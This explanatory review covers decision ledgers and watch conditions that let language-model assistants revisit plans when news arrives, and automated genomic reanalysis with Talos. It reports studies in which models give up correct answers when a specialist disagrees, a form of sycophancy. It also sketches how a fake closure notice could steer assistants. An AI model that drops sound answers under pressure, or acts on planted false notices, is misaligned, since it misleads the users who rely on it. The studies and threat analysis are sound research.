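The remaining option is to get some information about outcomes sooner. Solozobov suggests tracking customer complaints, the rate at which staff override the model, and labels that arrive early, but did not build or test monitors for these. Each can mislead. Early fraud labels, for example, come from customers who check their statements, and the frauds they report may be the obvious ones. A random sample avoids this bias if experts can establish the right answer for the sampled cases without waiting. Experts can often do this for a model that reads X-rays, but nobody can for one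 that predicts death within two weeks. With the sequential test described earlier, an audit of 25 random cases a week would take about seven weeks to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 16%, whether or not the inputs had changed.

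## Matching new information to the decisions it affects

A context change, such as a new guideline or a cancelled train, tends to affect only a few earlier decisions, so someone has to work out which ones. The US transplant network had to do this for patients whose waiting times depended on the old kidney formula, and genetics laboratories do it when the interpretation of an old test result changes. Language-model assistants now make decisions that users carry out hours or days later, and for these decisions the matching has to happen before the user acts.

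Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, propose a decision ledger for decision-support assistants, which is a lasting record of each open decision with its times, its evidence and the things it depends on. When new information arrives, software searches the ledger for decisions it might overturn.

### A dinner choice overtaken by a power cut

At 13:05, a user asks an assistant for the best-rated restaurant within a 20-minute walk, for dinner at 20:30 that evening. The assistant compares Lovage Corner (rated 4.6, in the Bellhaven district) with Red Bistro (rated 4.2, in Moorside) and picks Lovage Corner. At 18:40, the grid operator announces that urgent work at its Gorran substation will cut power from 19:50 until after midnight to every area the substation supplies. The announcement doesn't mention Lovage Corner or Bellhaven, but the substation supplies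 Bellhaven, so the restaurant will be closed at 20:30.

Merimi and colleagues describe a decision by six times. Two are when someone wrote the evidence and when the assistant last verified it. The other four are the decision itself, the revision deadline, the action and the moment when the outcome becomes known. The revision deadline is the last point at which the decision can still change, for example when an order ships or a train leaves. In the dinner case, the decision is made at 13:05, the revision deadline is 19:00 and the action is at 20:30. The announcement comes 20 minutes before the deadline and is one of 30 notices published since 13:05. If it had come at 19:05, even a perfect search would have been too late.

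### The limit on what fresh evidence can guarantee

Looking up the latest facts before deciding is the usual remedy for stale evidence, but it could not have helped here because the announcement did not exist at 13:05. Merimi and colleagues work out how much such lookups can help in general.

Suppose a fact changes at a constant hazard rate λ, which means that its chance of changing in the next minute is the same however long it has held. Divide a period of length τ into n short steps. The fact survives each step with probability of about 1 − λτ/n, and it survives all of them with probability (1 − λτ/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λτ) as the steps get shorter. The age of the evidence when the user acts has two parts, the time from the last check to the decision (Δ_fresh) and the time from the decision to the action (Δ). Therefore:

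P(fact still holds at the action) = exp(−λ × Δ_fresh) × exp(−λ × Δ)

The first factor cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if the assistant checks the fact at the moment of deciding. The probability is therefore at most exp(−λΔ), however fresh the evidence was.

With a hazard of 0.01 an hour and 24 hours until the user acts, the probability that a fact still holds at that point is at most exp(−0.24), or 0.79. If the assistant relies on day-old evidence, the probability is 0.62, so a check just before answering is well worth making. If the decision depends on three independent facts, each with the same hazard, the exponents add up and the limit falls to exp(−0.72), or 0.49. To be 95% sure of all three, the user would have to act within about 1.7 hours of the check.

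Real facts often change in bursts and often stop being true together, as when one substation supplies both the restaurant and the tram. If the three facts tend to fail together, the limit for all three lies between 0.49 and 0.79. The hazard rate should also exclude changes already announced, since a search at decision time could find them. The remaining risk falls only if the assistant decides later, which shortens Δ, or keeps receiving news after it has decided.

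### Watch conditions and the router

When the assistant decides, it writes a ledger entry with the chosen option, the alternatives, the evidence, the action time and the revision deadline. The entry also holds a dossier of background facts that the assistant came across while deciding. The dossier for Lovage Corner has 12 facts. One is that locals call Bellhaven the Chime Green, and another is that the Gorran substation supplies it. Four cover things that a diner on foot doesn't need, such as a tram line and a car park. The other six are traps, which mention places that matter to other users' decisions.

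A router then compares each new notice with all the open entries, without calling a language model, and sends it to the three that match best. One version uses BM25, a keyword formula that gives rare words more weight, and another uses embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The matches depend on which text the router searches. The decision's own text contains "Lovage Corner" and "Bellhaven" but not "Gorran", so a keyword search there misses the power cut. A search of the whole dossier finds the power cut but also picks up news about trams and parking.

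Watch conditions are meant to avoid both problems. At decision time, a language model writes three to eight statements describing events that would stop the user's plan. It is told to name everything the plan relies on, including alternative names and upstream suppliers, and to leave out anything the user does not need. For this dinner, a condition might be "a power failure at the Gorran substation on Tuesday evening", and none should concern the tram, because the user will walk. The router then searches these conditions, and the BM25 version also searches the decision's text.

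At the revision deadline, the model reads the entry and any notices sent to it, then keeps or replaces the choice. If there are no notices, the choice stands and the model does no work.

Sending each notice to only three decisions works better in the test than it would in a real service. In the test that includes the dinner, no two decisions open at the same time depended on the same district or substation. In a city, one power cut could affect the plans of hundreds of users, and only three of them would be notified. A real service would probably need to send each notice to every decision whose match exceeded some threshold. The test also assumes that the second-best option stays available until the deadline, but by 19:00 other diners from Bellhaven might have filled Red Bistro.

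### The routing and judgment formula

Merimi and colleagues call a notice decisive if it appears between the decision and the revision deadline and blocks the chosen option during the planned activity. They split the final accuracy A into the work of the router and the work of the model:

A = (1 − π) × K + π × [ρ × S + (1 − ρ) × L]

- π is the share of decisions that should change.
- K is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand.
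- ρ, the routing recall, is the chance that the decisive notice reaches a decision that should change.
- S is the chance that the model switches once the notice has arrived.
- L is the chance that the model switches even though the notice never arrived.

The formula adds the probabilities of each way to reach a correct decision, so it holds for any router and any model. With π = 0.5, K = 0.9, ρ = 0.92, S = 0.97 and L = 0, the decisions that should stand contribute 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Those that should change contribute 0.5 × 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.446, for a total of 0.90. Perfect routing would add about 4 percentage points, and a model that never abandoned a sound decision would add 5.

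L normally indicates poor judgment, even though it raises accuracy. In the dinner case, Ministral 8B, a small model, correctly switched to Red Bistro when the router sent it six notices, none of them about Gorran. When it received all 30 notices, including the decisive one, it stayed with Lovage Corner.

### Results on invented decisions and news

Merimi and colleagues generated three sets of decisions. In Direct (110 decisions), the decisive notice names the option or a dependency stated in the evidence. Stress (75 decisions) adds misleading notices, such as the closure of a different place with a similar name. Indirect (128 decisions, including the dinner) also uses other names and upstream suppliers, and half of its decisions should change. On average, between 79 and 128 notices appeared while a decision was open.

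They ran Qwen3-8B on Direct, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3-235B on Stress. The table gives the main results for Indirect, on which they ran Claude, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B. "Traps delivered" counts the notices, out of 96, that reached a decision whose dossier mentions the same place in an irrelevant role.

| What the model received | Decisive notices delivered | Traps delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
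|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Notices naming the option | 25% | 0 | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Keyword search of the decision text | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword search with the whole dossier | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Keyword search with watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Every notice | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

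The first row follows from the test's design, because a model with no news keeps every choice and half of the choices are wrong. The more informative result is that all three models switched in at least 91% of cases once the decisive notice arrived. For Claude, nearly all the remaining difficulty was in matching the notice to the right decision.

Watch conditions worked clearly better than the decision text alone. Across the three models, 52 decisions were right only with watch conditions and 23 only with the decision text. The advantage over the whole dossier was 26 to 16, which could easily be chance, and Claude did slightly better with the dossier. Claude also did as well when it read every notice, though it processed about three times as much text. For a strong model, the ledger mainly saved money in this test. That saving would matter more in a real news stream, where reading everything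 for every decision soon becomes impractical.

The weaker models instead tended to change decisions that should have stood. With every router that searched by keyword or embedding, Qwen3-235B and Ministral kept fewer than half of these decisions. When a trap reached one of them, Ministral's rate of needless switching rose from 72% to 84%, and Claude's from 9% to 14%. On Direct, Qwen3-8B scored 72% with an embedding search and 55% when it received every notice.

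The quality of the watch conditions also depends on which model writes them. Claude wrote them for all the models on Stress and Indirect. On Direct, Qwen3-8B wrote its own and scored 63%, compared with 72% using plain embedding search, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

### Mistakes about when a change applies

To test judgment on its own, Merimi and colleagues gave the models only the notices related to each decision. Claude then kept all 64 decisions in Indirect that should have stood, while Qwen3-235B kept 41% of them and Ministral kept 19%.

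Most of their errors involved timing. In 16 of these decisions, the disruption ended before the activity began, and both weaker models abandoned every one. In another 16, the disruption began after the activity finished, and Qwen3-235B kept 31% of those while Ministral kept none. They did better with harmless news, such as new street lighting, keeping 69% and 50% of those decisions respectively. They seem to have reacted to the announcement of a disruption without checking its hours, despite instructions to ignore changes that would not be in effect.

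A simple rule can do part of this check. The time filter reads the start time in a notice and drops the notice if the disruption begins after the activity ends. On Stress, it raised Qwen3-235B from 85.3% to 92.0%, a gain of five correct decisions out of 75, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol's scores did not change. The filter doesn't drop notices about disruptions that are already over, which were the other common source of error, but it would be easy to add a comparison of end times.

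All the places and notices in these tests are fictional, so the models can't answer from memory and every decision has an exact right answer. That makes the tests good evidence about how the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence about how accurate a real assistant would be. The notices are a sentence or two long and include their start and end times, while real news is often vague about both. Half of the decisions in Indirect should change, which is surely far more than in ordinary life. The dossier also already contains the fact that Gorran supplies Bellhaven, which a real assistant might never have looked up.

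### Finding dependencies that nobody stated

Language models do not yet reliably notice on their own which earlier decisions new information affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, says they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but a good assistant should stop suggesting bike routes. The paper includes 400 cases of this kind, placed within long chat histories.

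Each case included three prompts: a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a question that took it for granted ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and a request for help that depended on the new situation, such as a commuting plan. The best model tested, in a set that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time. Stronger models have appeared since May 2026, so that figure is probably out of date. The models without a separate memory system often accepted the outdated assumption in the question, even though they could generally read the whole history.

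One alternative is to record the dependencies and have ordinary software follow them. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply it to the memory of language-model assistants. When a hotel sells out, the software marks the old record of available rooms as superseded and any claim that relied on it as needing verification. It keeps the booking decision that used the claim, but only as history. It also keeps a similar record that did not depend on the rooms, which a search for similar text might wrongly discard.

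Wang and colleagues tested this with 300 questions. Without the step that passes a change along the dependencies, wrong final answers rose from 3 to 11, which fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also supplied the dependencies ready-made. Extracting them from ordinary conversation is probably harder, and the researchers leave that for later work.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, explains why a model should not judge each stored result separately. For example, an assistant has filtered hotels by location and then by rating when the user says, "I'd rather be near the airport." The rating rule has not changed, so a model that checks only the rating step will keep its result, which is now a list of hotels in the wrong area. If the user had instead changed something that affected neither step, the rating step would have looked the same,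 and the model should have kept its result. Any fixed rule based only on that step must therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

Chowdhury instead asked the model only what kind of change the user had made, and had software pass the answer along the recorded dependencies. In 188 artificial cases, this method recovered all the work that the assistant could safely reuse, with each of the three models tested. When the same models judged each step separately, they recovered 28%, 4% and none of it, and two of them also reused results that were no longer valid. The method needs a complete record of dependencies. Where the record might have gaps, treating a step as dependent on everything is safe but means redoing more work.

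### Needless reversals

Reopening a decision gives the model a chance to spoil a good one. In the routing formula, an assistant that never revises anything has an accuracy of 1 − π. Revising does better only if:

π × [ρ × S + (1 − ρ) × L] > (1 − π) × (1 − K)

With the values used earlier, this requires π to be above about 10%. If only 5% of decisions needed to change, revising would be 90% accurate and leaving every decision alone would be 95% accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ledger, because the tests deliberately sent misleading notices to sound decisions. In practice, most sound decisions might receive no notices, and K would then be higher.

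*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) derives the same rule for any yes-or-no answer that a model reconsiders. If the model's initial accuracy is *a*, revision helps only when the model is more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% initial accuracy, it must be more than nine times as likely.

In one experiment, models answered 1,989 questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After answering, the model was told that another assistant disagreed, but not why. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when the prompt described it as a specialist. All five main models lost accuracy after a specialist's disagreement, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

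Arguments can make a model less accurate. In a version of the test where the specialist gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini started with 91.8% of its answers right. It corrected 70% of its errors but also abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers. The corrections added 5.7 percentage points and the needless reversals removed 25.4, so its accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

Results vary among newer models. In a smaller test with no arguments, GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly reversed any answers and lost no points. The design is harsh because the other assistant always contradicts the model and never adds evidence, whereas a notice about a power cut contains new information. It is still a fair test of whether a model can tell new evidence from pressure.

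A more accurate model has more right answers to lose when it is challenged, and fewer errors to correct. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured how often ten mostly older models gave up a right answer after a wrong suggestion, and how often they accepted a right suggestion after a wrong answer. GPT-4o, with an initial accuracy of 83.3%, gave up 8.3% of its right answers and corrected 79.9% of its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an initial accuracy of 95.3%, gave up 4.7% and corrected 59.0%. If every answer were challenged in this way, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise by about 6 points and Gemini's would fall by about 2, even though Gemini resists wrong suggestions better. A high rate of accepting corrections is not enough either, since SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion in the study, right or wrong.

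Some models also change their answers in response to new information that is irrelevant to the question. In *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise conclusions, irrelevant updates wrongly changed the answer 36% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B on the easier problems and less than 1% of the time for GPT-5.1.

Models can also make the opposite error of keeping an answer that new evidence should change. *AbductionBench* (2026) includes 400 episodes in which a model has to identify the actor in a case while 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrive over several turns. The model named the same actor at every turn in 78.5% of the episodes, and it went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven. A general instruction to change answers more or less readily would therefore fix one failure and make the other worse.

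More specific instructions help somewhat. When Tang and Lin told three models to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change, the models abandoned 76 correct answers, down from 171. The instruction helped much less when the other assistant gave an argument. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4 adopted the wrong answer 20.2% of the time with the instruction and 24.7% without it. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a procedure closer to the ledger. The assistant writes down its claims and its confidence before it reads the user's reply. It then keeps the answer, checks it, asks the user or fixes it, depending on its earlier confidence and how detailed the reply is.

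### NoeVera's test of warranted and unwarranted reversals

A good test of revision has to include both evidence that should change a decision and evidence that should not. In *NoeVera*, Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) built such a test for technical advice on running language models efficiently. In each task, a system makes a recommendation and then receives new evidence, which invalidates the recommendation in half of the tasks and leaves it intact in the other half. NoeVera itself is a research assistant that stores its sources, its conclusions and the conditions under which each finding holds.

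The main results come from 14 tasks that the developers did not use for tuning. Each was run three times, giving 21 decisions that should change and 21 that should stand. Hybrid RAG answers in a single step from documents it looks up, and ReAct is a general assistant that can search and read over several steps.

| System | Warranted revisions made | Unwarranted reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid RAG | 33% | 29% |
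| Hybrid RAG with NoeVera's instructions | 57% | 14% |
| ReAct | 43% | 19% |
| ReAct with NoeVera's instructions | 62% | 10% |
| NoeVera | 76% | 5% |

Much of the improvement came from the instructions, which include a set procedure for revising a decision. When Guha Neogi and colleagues gave the same instructions to the other two systems, the gap in overall scores shrank by about two-thirds. This is encouraging for anyone with an existing assistant, because instructions are much easier to copy than a whole knowledge base.

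Of 21 decisions, NoeVera reversed one without good reason (5%), ReAct with the same instructions reversed two (10%), and plain Hybrid RAG reversed six (29%). The difference of one decision is too small to show that NoeVera makes fewer unwarranted reversals than ReAct with the same instructions. NoeVera's advantage in the overall score, which other language models assigned, was statistically significant, but it failed to make about a quarter of the revisions that the new evidence warranted.

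### False news and confirmation by the user

The decision ledger treats every notice as true. Since the models nearly always switched when a decisive notice arrived, a false notice in the same format would probably make them switch almost as often. A restaurant owner could post a fake closure notice for a rival, and assistants across the district might send their users elsewhere. Watch conditions could help an attacker who guessed them, because a notice that matched them closely would go straight to the decision.

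Information about a source affects how often models change their answers. In another of Tang and Lin's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8% of its answers when a specialist disagreed, but only 1.4% when the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong. Mentioning a good track record raised the rate for all five models in that test. An assistant should therefore use its own records to judge a source's reliability and ignore what the notice claims about its author. For example, it could accept a report of a power cut from the grid operator's own feed, but look for a second source if the report came from an unknown account.

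Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying sources and, for decisions with serious consequences, asking the user to confirm. Confirmation guards against both false news and needless reversals, but it takes up the user's attention. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 decisions, of which 20 should change, and routing and switching work as well as in the earlier example. With K at 0.9, it would propose about 18 necessary changes and 98 needless ones. A user who found that five out of six proposals were needless might soon approve or dismiss them without reading. The nurses at Michigan similarly had more sepsis alerts than they could use. With K at 0.99, the assistant would propose only about 10 needless changes, fewer than the 18 or so necessary ones.

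It also makes sense to ask only when a mistake would be hard to undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an assistant's actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others, such as creating a file, can be undone exactly. A third class can be remedied but not undone exactly, such as booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee or sending an email that can be followed by a correction. Actions in the last class, such as settled payments, cannot be undone at all.

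Zhai and colleagues tested what happens when a user's wishes change after an assistant has already taken a step that conflicts with the new ones. The tools were simulated, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5. An assistant that ignored the change averaged 1.99, while one that learned of it midway and started again from scratch averaged 3.17. Going back only to the first conflicting step worked about as well as starting again. Neither approach matched an assistant that knew the new wishes from the start, which averaged 3.79.

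The assistant also needs a default for when the user doesn't reply before the revision deadline. The accuracy formula counts a needless switch and a missed switch as equally bad, although one can do much more harm than the other. At dinner, a needless switch means eating at a restaurant rated 4.2 instead of 4.6, while a missed switch means arriving to find the restaurant closed. If a missed switch is ten times as bad, revising is worthwhile once about 1% of decisions need to change, compared with 10% when the two errors count equally. With 20 minutes left and no answer, the assistant should therefore switch to Red Bistro and tell the user why. If the news were instead a reason to cancel a non-refundable flight, and only one unverified source had reported it, the better default would be to keep the booking and keep trying to reach the user.

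## Reopening past decisions at scale

A decision ledger works because the assistant writes down what each choice depends on. Genetics laboratories hold thousands of old results whose dependencies nobody could have fully listed at the time. When a laboratory finds no cause for a child's illness, it can't set a watch condition for a gene that researchers will link to that illness three years later. Someone has to repeatedly reanalyse the stored data of every undiagnosed patient to learn whether the results still stand.

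### Why a negative result can become positive

A genetic test for rare disease reads either a patient's whole genome or the exome, the small part that codes for proteins. Software then lists the variants, the places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference. There can be millions, nearly all of them harmless, and the laboratory has to work out which one or two, if any, explain the illness. More than half of patients get no diagnosis from their first test.

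The knowledge used to interpret the same DNA changes after the first analysis. Best, Fehlberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* that OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases, gains about 200 entries a year. ClinVar, a public database of judgments about individual variants, holds more than four million of them. Newer software also finds variants that older programs missed, and a child may develop symptoms that point to a gene nobody had reason to suspect. In a review of 29 studies that Best and colleagues cite, reanalysis produced a diagnosis for 10% of previously undiagnosed patients after a median of about two years.

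AZoLifeSciences' *Open-Source Genomic Tool Accelerates Diagnoses for Rare Diseases* (2026) describes Annabelle, a five-year-old Australian girl with severe disabilities. She joined a study that sequences the DNA of critically ill newborns, and the researchers kept her data. Years later, a reanalysis identified ReNU syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. Her mother thinks an earlier diagnosis could have led to better treatment for the seizures Annabelle had for years.

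### How Talos reanalyses stored data

Talos, an open-source program from Australian and American researchers, found Annabelle's diagnosis. It starts from the list of variants a laboratory already has on file. On the first run, it adds facts that rarely change, such as how common each variant is in the population and its probable effect on the protein. Talos saves these annotations so that later runs can skip the slowest part.

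Before each new Talos run, usually monthly, staff download the latest versions of two public databases. ClinVar covers individual variants, and PanelApp Australia lists genes with a grade for the evidence that each one causes a disease and a note of how the disease is inherited. By default, Talos uses only the genes with the highest grade.

Talos then filters the variants using fixed rules, listed in the Centre for Population Genomics' *Features*. Some findings are enough on their own to keep a variant, for example if ClinVar classes it as pathogenic (disease-causing) or if the child has it and neither parent does. Weaker evidence, such as a prediction by the AI model AlphaMissense, counts only for the second faulty copy of a gene in a recessive disease, which requires both copies to be faulty. Talos also checks whether the variant fits the family's pattern of illness and can highlight genes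 that match the patient's symptoms.

The next step compares the results with those of the previous run. Each variant carries the date when Talos first reported it and the date when its evidence last changed, so a reviewer can hide everything that has stayed the same. The Centre for Population Genomics' *Putting the "Re" in "ReAnalysis"* explains that somebody has to give Talos the previous results file, and that without it every variant gets the current date. A laboratory that lost the file would therefore see its whole backlog marked as new.

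Experts then judge whether the remaining variants explain the illness. Victorian Clinical Genetics Services (VCGS), the first Australian laboratory to use Talos, describes its routine in *Automated reanalysis using Talos*. Every month, VCGS reanalyses eligible undiagnosed cases from 2019 onwards at no charge. Staff discuss any new findings with the doctors who ordered the original test before issuing an amended report. Patients can opt out through those doctors, and the laboratory doesn't report findings unrelated to the original question.

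### 241 diagnoses from old data

Welland and colleagues published the main test of Talos in June 2026, in the *Nature Medicine* paper *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale*. They first ran Talos on 1,089 people whose cases experts had already analysed by hand. Among trios (patients tested with both parents), Talos recovered 90% of the known diagnoses and returned an average of 1.3 variants per case.

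Microsoft's *Talos*, an account by two of the developers, adds that the 90% comes from critically ill Australian infants and children. In an American group that included adults, the figure was 87% (47 of 54). Both percentages exclude the kinds of diagnoses that Talos does not look for. Many of the misses were recessive variants that ClinVar did not yet support and that analysts had classified from other evidence. The developers accepted such misses to keep the lists short. Exomiser, a widely used program that ranks variants, did about as well as Talos when reviewers read its whole list, but significantly worse when they read only the top five.

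Welland and colleagues then ran Talos on 4,735 people whose earlier tests had found nothing. It led to 241 new diagnoses, a yield of 5.1%. Newly discovered links between genes and diseases accounted for 78 of them (32%), and new evidence about individual variants for 54 (22%). The other 109 (45%) came from better analysis. In some of those cases, the first laboratory had not examined the relevant type of variant, or had searched too narrowly for genes that matched the symptoms.

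Only 132 of the diagnoses, or 2.8% of the people tested, clearly depended on new knowledge about genes or variants. A more thorough analysis might have found many of the rest the first time. The distinction hardly matters to the patients, but a laboratory that already uses up-to-date methods can expect a yield below 5.1%.

The choice of database also mattered. When Talos found the diagnoses that depended on new gene links, OMIM did not yet list 59% of those links.

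### Delay, cost and the number of variants to review

The median time from the publication of new evidence to a diagnosis was 32 days, and the shortest was one day. The median probably covers only patients who were already in the monthly programme. Microsoft describes another patient who waited years for a diagnosis because nobody looked again, although the crucial discovery came one month after the original test. The programme ran for 29 monthly cycles, and 92% of diagnoses came the first time Talos examined a group of patients. That leaves about 19 diagnoses from all the later cycles, so the median may rest on few cases.

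Computing costs less than $12 per 1,000 genomes for the first run and less than $2 a year for monthly reruns. Nearly all the expense is the time people spend reviewing the results.

For a laboratory with 10,000 stored cases, the first run would return about 13,000 variants (10,000 × 1.3). In the monthly cycles, Talos returned one variant per 200 cases, so this laboratory would receive 50 a month. The table compares this with a program that returned its full list every time. The review time is assumed to be eight minutes per variant, the sum of the average times for two rounds of review in a Boston project described below.

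| | First run | Each later month | Whole first year | Review time in first year | Review time in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list every time | 13,000 | 13,000 | 156,000 | 20,800 hours | 20,800 hours |
| Only what has changed | 13,000 | 50 | 13,550 | 1,807 hours | 80 hours |

The laboratory would need about 12 full-time reviewers to check the full list, and they would spend nearly all their time on variants they had already rejected. If only the changes were reviewed, one person could clear the backlog in about a year and then spend less than seven hours a month on review. Running Talos more often adds almost no review work, because each change appears only once. A yearly run would produce about the same 600 variants, all in one batch.

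The first run would probably return more than 13,000 variants, because the figure of 1.3 comes from trios (a child tested with both parents), while most of the 4,735 undiagnosed people were tested alone. Without the parents' DNA, software can't identify which variants are new rather than inherited, so it has to keep more of them as candidates.

Hiding unchanged variants can also prolong a reviewer's mistake. If a reviewer wrongly rejects the right variant on the first run, it will stay hidden until the evidence for it changes, which may take years. A laboratory could guard against this by having a second person check a random sample of rejected variants.

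Language models can search more widely than fixed rules, but nobody knows yet how much review they would require. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study in which o3 Deep Research, now an old model, proposed explanations for 376 unsolved cases that specialists had already analysed. In one case, the model inferred from a run of poor-quality readings that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing. The data listed no such deletion, but further sequencing confirmed it. Doctors confirmed diagnoses in 18 cases (4.8%), although others had already made seven of these diagnoses, which were missing from the research team's records. The study did not measure how many wrong suggestions the experts had to read.

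### The Boston pilot

After a variant passes review, the finding still has to reach the patient. In *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe how difficult this was at Boston Children's Hospital. Between July 2024 and May 2025, the hospital reanalysed data from 2,144 patients who had no reported variants or whose original reports were unavailable.

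A neural network scored 62,637 variants and flagged 310. A bioinformatician rejected 253, most often because the gene's disease did not match the patient's symptoms. Such rejections could also serve as training data. A second reviewer removed another 12, nine of which were already in the patients' records. That left 45 variants in 42 patients. The hospital sent each case to a doctor who knew the patient, and in 33 of the 42 cases the doctor thought the variant was probably the cause.

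Because of staff turnover, the hospital had to find a different doctor to take responsibility in 24 of the 42 cases. Over half of the patients had been tested by Claritas Genomics, a laboratory that closed in 2017, and many of them had not visited the hospital for years. Confirming their results required new samples, and the hospital had to set aside money for cases in which insurers would not pay.

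Of the 33 patients with a probable cause, five already had the finding from research studies, five could not be traced and two had died. Another 15 cases were still in progress when the paper appeared. Five patients had received reports of variants still officially classed as uncertain but likely to help with their care, and one had received a report of a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant.

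The pilot was small, and its oldest cases were unusually hard to follow up, but it still suggests that the 1,807 hours in the table leave out much of the work. At Talos's yield, 10,000 stored cases would lead to about 510 diagnoses, each needing a doctor, a confirmed result and a conversation with the family. If this follow-up took four hours per diagnosis, it would add about 2,000 hours, more than reviewing all the variants.

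### Who should look again, and who should tell the patient

No law explicitly requires laboratories or doctors to routinely reinterpret old genetic results, and no court has held anyone liable for failing to do so, according to *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (Sentell and Zawati, 2025). In *Williams v. Quest/Athena*, a mother whose child had died sued a laboratory over its classification of the child's genetic variant. The laboratory won because the evidence did not establish that the classification had caused the death, so the case did not settle whether failing to reinterpret old results can create liability.

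Professional bodies disagree about how far the duty goes. The Canadian College of Medical Geneticists describes a "push and pull" arrangement, in which doctors request updates and laboratories send out important changes they come across. It does not expect laboratories to search for such changes. The European Society of Human Genetics does not expect this either, but says that once a laboratory reclassifies a variant, it must find the other patients who have it and contact their doctors. An ethics committee of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics adds that laboratories should tell doctors about newly discovered links between genes and diseases.

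Ethicists are divided too. Appelbaum and colleagues, whose argument Sentell and Zawati summarise, think that anyone who offers a genetic test takes on a duty to keep its interpretation current. Watts and Newson reply that laboratories can't afford to recheck everything and never promised to. Cheap automation weakens the objection about cost, at least for the search itself, but the Boston pilot suggests that it still applies to confirming results and tracing patients.

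Sentell and Zawati propose that laboratories monitor the variants they have reported. Doctors would request a full reanalysis when a patient's symptoms or family history change, and make reasonable efforts to pass on new results. Patients would keep their contact details up to date. This division of work is sensible, but if a patient's report listed no variants and their symptoms have not changed, neither the laboratory nor the doctor has a reason to look again. Many of the 78 people whom Talos diagnosed through newly discovered gene links were probably in that position.

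Clinicians and laboratories each tend to assign reinterpretation to the other. In a survey that Sentell and Zawati cite, 59% of clinicians thought that laboratories should start a reinterpretation, but only 39% of laboratory directors agreed.

King, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis*, held focus groups with 21 Australian genetics professionals in August 2022. The participants supported automated reanalysis but wanted a person to check every result before a patient heard about it. They disagreed about how to prioritize reanalysis cases. One would have put them first, because finally giving a family an answer is satisfying. Another would have put them last, because no doctor was actively treating those patients. Others would have ranked them by urgency alongside all other cases, which seems fairest, since a pregnancy or a sudden decline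 can make an old case urgent.

They also worried about patients nobody could find and results that patients might not want. One scientist asked what to do if a family withdrew consent after the laboratory had already seen an important variant. A laboratory can avoid some of these dilemmas by asking patients before the first test whether they want to hear about later findings. That won't help with people tested years ago, when few doctors discussed reanalysis. In what King and colleagues call an extreme case, a British doctor spent five hours contacting hospitals in several countries to return one patient's result.

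### Scheduled, event-triggered and requested review

An organisation can reopen decisions on a schedule, when a particular event occurs, or when somebody asks. Before its pilot, Boston relied mainly on requests. Doctors had asked the laboratory to reanalyse only 6.9% of patients tested since April 2019, on average more than two years after the first test. Reanalysis changed the report for 17% of these patients, a high rate, probably because doctors chose promising cases. White, non-Hispanic patients were more likely to get a reanalysis (9%) than other patients whose race or ethnicity was known (5%). The laboratory also offered only one free reanalysis per patient, so a doctor who asked too early could use it up without benefit.

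Event-triggered review is the fastest way to reopen past decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* (2026) describes an ideal system that would alert doctors whenever new evidence emerges about a reported variant or a newly described gene matches a patient. The first kind of alert is fairly easy, because the laboratory can look up everyone whose report names the variant. For the second, the laboratory has to search the stored genomes of everyone without a diagnosis, as Talos does every month.

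Scheduled runs add an average wait of half the interval between them. If about 15 of the 32 days in the Talos study were spent waiting for the next monthly run, the review and other steps took about 17. With yearly runs, the total would be roughly 200 days. Going from yearly to monthly runs would save about five and a half months per diagnosis, while replacing monthly runs with instant alerts would save only another two weeks. Monthly runs seem frequent enough for most rare diseases.

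When only the family knows about a change, such as a child's first seizure, the laboratory still depends on requests, because neither databases nor schedules can detect it. At VCGS, a reanalysis that uses new clinical information requires a detailed request and a fee. The fee is understandable because the work is manual, but it may discourage the people whose cases have changed most. Boston's software extracts symptoms from doctors' notes every month, but this works only for patients who still visit the hospital.

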